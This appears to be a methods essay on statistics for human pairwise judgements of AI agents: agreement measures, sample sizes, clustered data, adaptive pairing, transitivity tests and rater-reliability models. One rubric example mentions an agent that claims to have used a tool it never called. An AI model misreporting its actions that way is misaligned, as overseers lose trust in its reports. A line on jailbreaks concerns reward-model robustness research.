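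| Study | Raters | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 12 authors and employees, three per pair | Either one, equivalent, both poor, can't judge | All three agreed on 31 of 81 pairs |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 colleagues, three per pair | Either one | 67.6% raw, alpha 0.35 |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 hired experts, all on every pair | Either one, tie | 82% to 85% raw |
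| Wang and colleagues | 2 annotators with rubrics | Either one | Kappa 0.71 to 0.86 |

These figures are on different scales. Tang and colleagues count only unanimous answers, and treat both "equivalent" and "both poor" as ties. Their raters chose each simulation about a third of the time and called a tie about as often. They were unanimous on 31 of the 81 pairs, compared with about 9 expected from guessing. Raw agreement must lie between 38% and 59%, depending on how many of the other 50 pairs were 2–1 splits, so kappa is between 0.07 and 0.38. Chang and colleagues' raters were unanimous on 51% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

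Tang and colleagues also repeated one pair for each rater, and 8 of the 12 raters gave the same answer both times. With so few repeats, the true rate of self-agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

Yang and colleagues report only raw agreement, but their counts allow a chance correction for the part of the study that compared three ways of describing a game to the agent. The method listed first won 66% of the judgements, tied 19% and lost 15%, so chance agreement is 49%. With raw agreement of 81.7%, Fleiss' kappa is about 0.64. If the sides were randomised and answers recorded as "left" or "right", kappa would be about 0.71, because neither side would win more often, which lowers chance agreement. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore say how they coded the answers.

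Rubrics probably explain part of the spread. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a separate rubric for each type of task. Under the planning rubric, for example, an agent that claims to have used a tool it never called gets the lowest score, and an annotator can check this in the log. Tang and colleagues asked about overall faithfulness, which left raters to decide for themselves how to weigh layout, motion and physical plausibility. Written definitions are not enough to produce agreement, though, since Chang and colleagues also provided them. A rubric can also make raters agree even if its criteria are the wrong ones.

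Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. In Chang and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three raters felt certain, and 0.27 on the rest. Wang and colleagues had removed many difficult pairs before any person saw them. Three language models scored each record, the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a review, and another model had to confirm each preference. Their kappas would therefore probably be lower on a random sample of agents' work. The effect of filtering may be modest, though. When Chang and colleagues removed pairs that failed a check by two language models, alpha among their human raters rose only from 0.35 to 0.38.

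The games in the study by Yang and colleagues often differed greatly in quality. In one comparison, the preferred way of describing a game won 81% of the judgements. The reviewers were hired experts who played each game to the end, so their experience and thoroughness may also have helped.

Tie options can raise or lower agreement. Suppose two raters always agree on the 60% of pairs with a visible difference and see no difference in the other 40%.

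- If both have to choose, they guess on the 40% and agree on half of those pairs. Raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.6.
- If both answer "tie" when they see no difference, they always agree and kappa is 1.
- If one answers "tie" and the other guesses, they agree on only 60% of pairs and kappa is 0.43.

Because the raters see the same things in all three cases, instructions on when to call a tie can improve agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

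Wang and colleagues call their kappas "substantial" to "almost perfect", following a common convention, but these labels don't show whether the choices are good enough to train an agent. In a study with 50 raters and a simulated walking robot, agreement did not predict whether training succeeded.

### What more raters buy

If raters disagree because they make independent mistakes, a majority vote helps. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

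0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Errors that raters share remove much of this gain. Suppose instead that a misleading camera angle fools every rater on 20% of pairs, and on the other pairs each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
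| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

With the misleading camera angle, adding raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. If the raters shared all their errors, it would stay at 70%.

In this example, choosing the group of raters with higher agreement would produce a less accurate majority vote. Raters with independent errors agree on 58% of pairs (a kappa of 0.16), while raters with the shared blind spot agree on 82.5% (a kappa of 0.65). If errors are independent, collecting more votes per pair can make up for low agreement at fairly low cost, but researchers can't tell from agreement statistics whether the errors are independent.

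Majority votes also discard information that the Bradley-Terry model needs, because a 5–4 vote counts the same as a 9–0 vote. So Tang and colleagues fitted their scores to all 243 valid judgements instead of 81 majority votes.

### What more comparisons buy

To decide how many comparisons to collect, a researcher first has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose raters truly prefer agent A to agent B in a proportion *p* of comparisons. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal agents, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent comparisons required is approximately

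*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 783 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

The number of comparisons needed to tell two agents apart roughly quadruples when the preference rate is half as far from 50%. A few dozen are usually enough to detect a large improvement, but distinguishing two nearly equal agents can take more comparisons than the answer is worth.

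Ties and careless answers further increase the number of comparisons needed. If raters call 37% of pairs a draw, as they did in BASALT, a researcher who counts only decisive answers needs about 308 comparisons to get 194 of them. If a fifth of answers are random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%, and the researcher needs about 305 comparisons instead of 194.

With ten agents there are 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Fitting one set of scores to all the comparisons uses the data more efficiently, since A's and B's results against C also help to compare A with B. But anyone who picks out the largest gap after seeing the scores still needs a stricter test than 5%.

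### When comparisons are not independent

The figure of 194 applies only if the comparisons are independent. In practice, researchers reuse raters, tasks and starting states, and answers that share one of these tend to favour the same agent.

If comparisons come in equal groups, or *clusters*, of *m*, and any two answers in the same cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* comparisons are worth about

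effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

When several raters judge the same pair of recordings, *ρ* is roughly equal to Fleiss' kappa. Yang and colleagues had six reviewers judge 124 pairs for each comparison of two ways to describe a game, giving 744 judgements per comparison. With a kappa of 0.64, those 744 judgements carry only about as much information as 180 independent ones. Extra raters are less useful when agreement is high, so after the first two or three it is usually better to collect new runs of the agents.

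The number of starting states can limit the effective number of comparisons. Suppose raters make 20 comparisons in each of ten Minecraft worlds, and answers from the same world have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 comparisons then give about as much information as 69 independent ones. Adding raters can't raise the effective number above 10 / 0.1 = 100, so a researcher would need more than ten worlds to reach 194.

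Researchers rarely know *ρ* in advance, but they can estimate the uncertainty afterwards by resampling whole clusters, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. Tang and colleagues treated each source video as a cluster, because several comparisons could come from the same video.

1. Group the comparisons by source video, which gave them 39 clusters.
2. Draw 39 clusters at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the judgements in each cluster drawn.
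3. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores again.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores for each agent is its confidence interval.

Resampling individual judgements would make the intervals too narrow, because it treats three judgements of the same pair as if they came from three different pairs.

Tang and colleagues did not resample their 12 raters, and they note that their intervals apply only to this group. Rankings from another dozen people might differ by more than the intervals suggest. To account for this, a researcher can draw raters with replacement as well, and weight each judgement by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its video was drawn. With few raters or worlds, even these intervals are unreliable, because resampling can't reproduce kinds of rater or world that the study never included.

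### How adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Educational researchers have long experience of these problems. In *comparative judgement*, teachers compare pupils' work two pieces at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into marks. Researchers often measure the result by its *scale separation reliability*, which Bramley's *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (2015) defines as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated scores:

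reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points and each score has a standard error of 80, the reliability is (40,000 − 6,400) / 40,000 = 0.84. If the agents were closer together, with a standard deviation of 100, the same standard error would give a reliability of 0.36. Reliability therefore depends on which agents take part as well as on the raters. Adding an expert human and a random agent, as the BASALT organisers did, would raise reliability without making the ranking of the other agents any more certain.

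Adaptive pairing, which matches items with similar current scores, can also inflate the figure. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. Essays that win early by luck rise, and the software pairs them with other early winners. The next win then counts as a win over a strong essay and raises the score further, while early losers sink in the same way. Few comparisons link the top to the bottom, so little evidence corrects the mistake. The scores spread out, and the formula counts the extra spread as true differences.

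Bramley used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability. RM Compare, which offers adaptive software, acknowledges in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that the effect appeared even with random data. Vitello and Bramley (2017) then tested for it with real judges in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. Reliability was lower without adaptive pairing, at 0.72, but the scores correlated slightly better with external measures, so the higher reliability under adaptive pairing had not made the scores more valid.

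*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that these concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and led No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. But adaptive schemes obtain more information from each judgement, so abandoning them because of a misleading statistic may be an overreaction if a better one is available.

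*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma) lists two other conditions under which earlier research found that the statistic may be too high: when raters apply different standards, and when the items truly differ very little. Both are likely with agents, because raters may disagree about whether speed or steadiness matters more, and the teams in a competition are often closely matched.

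A more transparent check is to divide the raters into two groups, fit scores to each group's judgements separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. No More Marking's guidance page *Reliability* recommends reporting this correlation alongside scale separation reliability, which it calls "contentious and arguably opaque". Each group needs its own independently chosen pairs, because otherwise a chance event early in the pairing could affect both sets of scores. The correlation still depends on how much the agents differ, and it can't detect errors that both groups share.

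A researcher who lets TrueSkill or a similar program choose the pairs can also run the program with coin tosses in place of raters. If the measured reliability is well above zero, the program's choice of pairs is inflating it.

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Verhavert and colleagues found that a scale separation reliability of 0.70 required at least 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces, ten agents would need 70 or 185 comparisons in total. These numbers come from pupils' work, so they are only a rough guide for agents, which may be closer together in quality or vary more from run to run.

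They also serve a different purpose from the figure of 194. If ten agents share 185 comparisons equally, each pair of agents is compared only about four times. That may be enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but it can't establish the order of agents close together in the ranking. The 2022 BASALT competition had around 15 players, which would need about 280 comparisons per task to reach 37 each. The organisers collected at least 682 valid answers on every task, and the order in the middle of the table was still uncertain.

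## Testing whether one scale fits the choices

More comparisons make scores more precise, but this helps only if a single scale can describe the choices. Suppose raters compare three walking policies, A, B and C, 20 times per pair. A beats B 15–5, B beats C 15–5, and C beats A 15–5. Each policy has 20 wins and 20 losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, when every pair actually split 75–25. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the raters couldn't tell the policies apart.

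The scores also mislead if some pairs get more comparisons than others. The choices have no overall winner, so which option scores highest depends on how often raters compare each pair. Suppose the win rates stay the same, but raters compare A with B 100 times. The best-fitting scores now put A 66 Elo points above C, and C 66 points above B. If raters had compared B with C 100 times instead, B would have come first.

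Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bradley-Terry, Elo and TrueSkill assume some form of transitivity, because they place every agent on one scale.

### How cycles arise

Raters who never contradict themselves can produce a cycle when a program pools their choices. Suppose three raters care about different things.

| Rater | Cares most about | Order of preference |
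|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | A, B, C |
| 2 | Steadiness | B, C, A |
| 3 | Energy use | C, A, B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle. If the same mix of consistent raters judges every pair, the three win rates around the cycle can't add up to more than 200%. The 15–5 results add up to 225%, so differences between raters can't fully explain them, but chance might. Even if the true win rates added up to only 200%, 45 or more of the 60 choices would follow the cycle about 11% of the time.

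A single rater can also produce a cycle by changing criteria. They might prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its steadiness and C to A for its energy use, because each is the most visible difference in that pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds artificial cycles this way from rated chatbot answers, choosing three answers that each beat another on a different quality.

One scale can fit preferences in which the value of one feature depends on another. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, describes human preferences as frequently intransitive. Its example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it might startle them. These preferences don't form a cycle, and one scale can fit them by giving the fast, silent robot a low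 score. The example only rules out a reward that adds a fixed amount for speed and another for silence.

### How much transitivity the models need

Because raters' choices vary, statisticians define transitivity in terms of win rates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out four conditions, each stricter than the last. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

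| Condition | Required win rate of A against C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half | 50% or more |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two rates | 60% or more |
| Strong | At least the larger of the other two rates | 80% or more |
| Linear, Bradley-Terry | Fixed by the scores | 85.7% |
| Linear, Thurstone with equal noise | Fixed by the scores | 86.3% |

Weak transitivity is the weakest condition that guarantees the agents can be ranked, possibly with ties. Linear transitivity means that each win rate depends only on the difference between the two agents' scores. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's simplest model both require it. Replacing partial return with regret changes what the scores measure, but the clips still have to fit on one scale.

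Thurstone's full law allows unequal noise, so choices can fit it without satisfying strong transitivity. Suppose policies A, B and C have true positions of 2, 1 and 0. The noise is 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C, which walks very well in some runs and falls over in others. A then beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 74% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, even though the three policies have a clear order.

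Win rates can also be partly linear and partly cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes how to separate the two parts. Suppose A leads B by 2 in log-odds (an 88% win rate), B leads C by 2, and A leads C by only 1 (73%). Adding the leads from A to B, B to C and C back to A gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. On a single scale the total would be zero, because the loop ends where it began. Dividing the 3 equally gives each pair a cyclic part of 1. Removing it leaves A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2, which fits one scale. The original win rates don't fit one scale, but A still beats C, so the preferences don't form a cycle. With the same linear part, C would beat A only if the cyclic part were larger than 2.

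### Comparing the fit with the data

The simplest test compares each pair's results with the model's predictions by calculating (observed − expected)² / expected for every count of wins and adding the results. The 15–5 cycle gives a total of 15. With three pairs and two free differences between scores, the total would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the Bradley-Terry model were true, and would reach 15 about once in 10,000 times.

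A poor fit can occur without a cycle. If A beats B 20–0, B beats C 20–0 and A beats C 13–7, the total is 27, even though every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. The researcher has to look at the individual pairs to find the cause of the poor fit.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, propose a related measure. For Bradley-Terry it is

misfit = sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × (observed win rate − predicted win rate)²

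which comes to 3.75 for the 15–5 cycle. A researcher can use simulation to judge whether a misfit is too large to be noise.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores and calculate the misfit.
2. Use the fitted scores to generate artificial choices, with the same number of comparisons per pair as in the real data.
3. Fit new scores to the artificial choices and calculate their misfit.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and find how often the artificial misfit is at least as large as the real one.

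These tests treat choices as independent. If the 20 choices for each pair came from five raters who watched the same four pairs of recordings, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, they would carry about as much information as seven independent choices. The total of 15 would shrink to 5, and chance alone would produce a larger total about 2.5% of the time. Ignoring this correlation could therefore make the effect of one unrepresentative recording look like a flaw in the model.

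The comparisons also have to contain closed loops. If a leaderboard compares every agent only with the same baseline, Bradley-Terry can reproduce all the win rates exactly, whatever the raters' preferences are. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect anything in such a design. The same problem affects most data for training reward models, because each clip usually appears in only one or two comparisons. To test transitivity among clips, researchers who have compared A with B and B with C have to deliberately collect a comparison of A with C.

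### Counting cycles

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 that researchers count the cycles among all groups of three items. Interpreting the count requires an estimate of how many cycles noise would produce. If raters choose at random, 25% of the groups will form cycles on average. Even if their choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, a single comparison per pair will produce a cycle 22% of the time.

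Counting also ignores how one-sided each result was. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added two overlapping cycles. The counting test detected the cycles 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, while their own test detected them 82% of the time. But their simulated comparisons recorded a margin of victory, which a choice between two clips doesn't provide. They report that the Bradley-Terry version of their test also worked in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory.

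Spreading comparisons thinly across many pairs makes a cycle harder to detect. In another of their simulations, most pairs had only two or three comparisons, but a few had 20. The test detected a weak cycle among the well-compared items 11% of the time when it used every pair, and 69% of the time when it used only the pairs with 20 comparisons. A researcher with a small budget should therefore choose a few sets of three items and compare the pairs within each set many times.

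Having many agents also helps. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that with *n* agents and *k* comparisons for every pair, the smallest departure from Bradley-Terry that a test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nk*). A study with many agents can therefore test the model with few comparisons per pair. But the result only gives the scaling, so a researcher can't use it to calculate how many comparisons ten agents need.

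### Looking for evidence of transitivity

If a test finds no violation of transitivity, the choices may be transitive, or there may be too few of them to tell. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that assumption is positive evidence that the agents can be ranked.

For three agents, take the win rates in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. With *n* comparisons per pair, calculate for each win rate *x*

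D = 2*n* [*x* ln(2*x*) + (1 − *x*) ln(2 − 2*x*)]

which measures how far *x* is from 50%, given the amount of data. Add up the values of D for the rates above 50%, and separately for those below. The smaller sum is the test statistic, and a value above 4.23 supports transitivity at the 5% level. With more than three agents, the lowest value among all triples counts.

Suppose A beats B 15–5, B beats C 15–5 and A beats C 18–2. The win rates around the circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) are 75%, 75% and 10%, and the D values are 5.2, 5.2 and 14.7. The smaller sum is 10.5, which is above the threshold of 4.23, so the data support an order. With closer results of 12–8, 12–8 and 14–6, the smaller sum is only 1.6. At those win rates, the researcher would need about 53 comparisons per pair to pass the threshold.

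Toyoda checked the test in simulations with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, so the cutoff is only approximate for 20. Real studies of agents have far fewer than 100 per pair. The 2022 BASALT competition had about 15 players and collected as few as six or seven valid answers per pair on a task. Collecting 100 per pair would take 10,500 answers per task and cost about $51,000 at the organisers' rate. Even then, a single closely matched triple could prevent the test from confirming an order.

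### Cycles in games and cycles in judgement

The clearest evidence against a single scale comes from games, where one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Such a cycle can be a real property of the players' strategies.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) fitted a model that allows cycles to professional matches in the strategy video game StarCraft II. The model predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In men's professional tennis, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, with 65.8% correct compared with 65.2%. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose from many kinds of unit and strategy, while tennis professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness.

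Their model also estimates that 70% of triples of StarCraft players violate strong transitivity, but a table of win rates filled in at random would violate it in 75% of triples. Only 1.9% of the pairs of players had met in the training data, so many of the estimated win rates must also be imprecise. The improvement in prediction is better evidence than the 70% figure.

Singh and Davidov tested nine seasons of the National Basketball Association and rejected a single linear scale in all nine. A team involved in cycles in one season had only about a 50% chance of being involved in the next, and you couldn't reliably predict where cycles would appear from knowing which teams were involved. Their model has no term for home advantage or injuries, so some of the misfit may come from those rather than from styles of play.

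None of this shows that people judge recorded behaviour in cycles. When two agents run separately, as in BASALT, neither can exploit the other's weakness, so any cycle in the choices must come from the raters, unusual recordings or chance. If raters watch agents play against each other, their choices can also reflect cycles in which agent beats which.

Direct evidence about judgements of agents is very scarce. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021), a study of self-driving policies, comes closest. Its illustrative example has a comfortable policy A, a fast policy B, and a policy R that picks A or B at random. In the example, 60% of people prefer A to B, but a majority prefer R to each of them, perhaps because R is acceptable on both comfort and speed. If people judged R by averaging their views of A and B, 45% would prefer R to A. Bhatia and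 colleagues saw a similar trend with real participants.

This suggests that people combine criteria in complicated ways, but it isn't a cycle, since R, A, B is a consistent order.

Several recent tests of transitivity concern language models rather than people. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between written answers, but tested transitivity only in the choices of language-model judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models violate strong transitivity significantly more than expected from noise, in every combination of model and dataset. It claims that strong transitivity holds in every statistical model in which noise disturbs a single ranking. But unequal noise can also break strong transitivity, as it did with the erratic policy C, so these violations don't necessarily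 mean that a language model has several rankings.

Researchers could measure cycles fairly easily by showing the same rater all three pairs from many sets of three clips. A rater with a stable order who slips on 10% of answers would still produce cycles in 9% of the sets, and would repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time, within the 79% to 89% range that Lyu and colleagues measured for robot-arm videos. Researchers can therefore use repeated pairs to estimate how many cycles slips would cause, and a clear excess would suggest that raters change criteria. The repeats should come from the same sets of clips, because people slip more often on close pairs.

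### What pooling does to disagreement

Raters can disagree because some are careless or because they want different things, and the two causes affect the scores differently. If every pair gets the same mix of raters, random guessing pulls all the win rates towards 50% but doesn't change the order. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, which fits Bradley-Terry exactly. If a fifth of all answers are guesses, the rates become 70%, 70% and 82%. From the first two rates, Bradley-Terry would predict 84.5% for A over C, so the misfit is small.

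Different standards can do more damage. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data, such as who the rater was or which criterion they used. They prove that when all pairs are sampled equally often, a Bradley-Terry model that ignores hidden context ranks the items by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each item by its average win rate against the others.

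With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores follow the order of total wins, because a higher score always means more expected wins and the fit makes each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

The Borda count can rank an agent first even though most raters prefer another. Suppose 45% of raters rank three agents A > B > C, 40% rank them B > C > A, 10% A > C > B, and 5% B > A > C. B then has the highest Borda count, although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

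| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Agent A beats both B and C, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first because B beats C so often. If the researcher removes C, A comes first. Including a weak agent can therefore change which of the two strong ones wins. A rater who wants A to win could also exploit this by claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score.

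The Borda count can also contradict *average utility*, the average benefit to everyone affected. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need the information and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons. Training on these choices would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

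Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell which option has the higher average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. They also note that average utility could be a dangerous goal, because it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

### When a poor fit does little harm

A researcher who only wants to rank agents can tolerate failures of linear transitivity, provided that strong transitivity holds. The model can be wrong about the distances between agents and still put them in the right order. Under strong transitivity, a better agent does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. With equal numbers of comparisons and enough data, the better agent therefore gets at least as many wins and at least as high a score.

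Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry still ranks items by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item, independently. Ordinary inattention might meet this condition. The condition would fail for the two gaits whose motor loads only experienced raters notice, because the raters' knowledge affects their judgement of one gait much more than the other.

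The fitting method matters more when the model is wrong. Makur and Singh analyse a method based on random walks between items instead of maximum likelihood, and prove that a small departure from Bradley-Terry can be enough to make its ranking differ from the Borda count. Two programs that nominally fit the same model could therefore rank the same agents differently, and running both is an easy way to check.

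The rewards used in training must be spaced correctly as well as ranked correctly, because the distances between them determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Errors at the top of the ranking also do more harm than errors in the middle, because training steers the agent toward the highest-ranked behaviour.

### Giving each rater a reliability

If the problem is unequal care, a model can estimate how reliable each rater is. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality *q* between 0 and 1. The rater follows Bradley-Terry with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin:

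P(rater picks A over B) = *q* × P(A beats B) + (1 − *q*) / 2

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is the same formula, with *q* fixed at 0.9 for everyone.

The program alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the raters' quality. Suppose a rater has a *q* of 0.8 and the current scores give A a 90% chance of beating B. If the rater picks A, the program calculates an 88% chance that the choice was a real judgement, and counts it as 0.88 of a choice. If the rater picks B, the choice counts as 0.44. Raters who often disagree with the scores end up with a low *q* and little influence.

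Aczel and colleagues tested this on comparisons of image-compression programs. With raters who had not passed a screening of their eyesight and displays, the study's model identified the official best program in 61% of resampled datasets, compared with 24% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that did not account for rater quality. With screened raters, both models identified it about 99% of the time or more. Even without screening, the two models' full rankings were about equally close to the official order, with rank correlations of 0.843 and 0.837. A company that sells this kind of evaluation paid for the study and employed Aczel and Theis.

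The model needs many comparisons from each of several raters to distinguish a careless rater from an unlucky one. More seriously, it treats disagreement as carelessness. If one experienced operator sees that a gait will burn out the motors and nine other raters don't, the model will probably give the operator less weight. Before using these weights, a researcher should check whether the raters with low estimated quality also contradict themselves on repeated pairs. Those who don't may have a different standard.

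### Separating standards

When raters have different standards, the researcher can fit separate scores for each group or ask about each criterion separately. Bhatia and colleagues take the second approach. The designer decides which combination of results is acceptable, for example that a policy should win at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. The program then looks for the policy, or random mixture of policies, that comes closest to this target against every alternative. In their driving study, people preferred the resulting mixture overall to one based on a single question about general preference.

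Separate scores require more data. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 194 independent comparisons, so four criteria would take 776. Splitting raters into four equal groups would also take 776. The designer also has to choose the criteria and the target, and the scores will still omit any criterion nobody thought of.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for cases where nobody has recorded which standard a rater used. The method estimates a mean and a spread for each item's score. One version uses Thurstone's law with a separate noise level for each item. A large spread suggests that raters disagree about that item because of factors missing from the model's inputs.

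A test of the method used comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels. The drop showed that something was missing, but the method can't identify what. A second version of the method gave lower figures for all three datasets, so no fixed value separates good data from bad.

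A designer can also use the spread to be cautious, by rewarding an answer according to a low estimate of its score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, and the cautious version of one of their models did so in 13%. The cautious version was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Under the same rule, a walking robot would avoid gaits that some raters like and others consider dangerous, but it would also avoid good gaits that careless raters had judged inconsistently.

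### Allowing cycles

The most flexible option is to estimate every pair's win rate separately. This assumes nothing about transitivity, but raters have to judge every pair. That is manageable for ten agents, whereas the 1,400 clips used to train a reward model in the 2017 experiments would form 979,300 pairs.

Other models allow cycles but assume that a few patterns explain most of them. Lee and Chen use such a model for StarCraft, and it could predict matches between players who had never met. The tennis results show that the extra flexibility can slightly reduce accuracy when one scale fits well. Lee and Chen's model also doesn't yet allow for differences between raters. A model can also be too inflexible, as in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, where one with only two dimensions failed to learn artificial cycles that a more flexible model captured.

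Okahara and colleagues separate an overall ranking from a cyclic part and estimate the uncertainty in both. Their model shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it, and gives a probability that each form of transitivity holds. This is more informative than a single test result, but they applied the model to contests for dominance between animals, not to raters' choices.

If the model shows a real cycle, there is no single best agent. One solution is the *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. For the 15–5 cycle, it would use each of the three walking policies a third of the time. The guarantee assumes that people judge a mixture by averaging their views of its parts, and Bhatia and colleagues found signs that they don't. Raters might like a robot that picks its gait at random more than this calculation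 predicts, or they might all dislike it.

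## Checking raters' choices against task success

Raters can agree, and their choices can fit a single scale, even when they prefer the wrong runs. If a task has a verifiable result, such as a cup in the right bowl, a researcher can directly test whether raters prefer successful runs. Someone other than the raters checks whether each run in a sample of pairs succeeded. The researcher then counts how often raters preferred the successful run, and looks for what decided their choices when both runs succeeded or both failed.

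### Sorting the pairs by outcome

Suppose raters have judged 200 pairs, and an independent check gives the following results.

| Outcome | Pairs | What the choices can show |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeded | 80 | Whether raters favour success (they chose the successful run in 72) |
| Both succeeded | 40 | What else raters value in a success |
| Both failed | 80 | What raters value in a failure |

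Only the pairs in the first row test whether raters favour success. In those pairs, raters favoured it 90% of the time (95% interval about 81% to 95%). The other 120 pairs don't test this, but they affect the agents' scores just as much.

A quicker check is to compare each agent's win rate with its success rate, but this reveals much less about the raters. Let *a* and *b* be the success rates of agents A and B, and let *r* be how often raters choose the successful run when only one succeeds. If they split evenly on all other pairs, then

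A's win rate = ½ + (*r* − ½)(*a* − *b*)

In this example, *r* is the probability that a rater chooses the successful run when only one of the two succeeds, and raters otherwise choose each run equally often. If agent A succeeds 50% of the time and agent B 10%, A wins 66% of comparisons when *r* is 0.9 and 54% when *r* is 0.6. The more successful agent wins more often in both cases, and with enough data the correlation between success and winning would be perfect. Raters can therefore choose the failed run over the successful one 40% of the time and still produce a strong correlation across agents.

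### Users who set their own tasks

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a website where people compared agents that operate a desktop computer. A user chose Windows or Ubuntu, set up the desktop and typed a task. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical virtual machines. After watching both, the user chose the better one or declared a tie, and marked each run as correct, partially correct or wrong.

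The site collected 3,418 votes from 1,058 users, of whom 821 were paid and 237 were members of the public. The researchers removed duplicate tasks, requests unrelated to operating a computer, sessions with technical faults and agents that performed very poorly. This left 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

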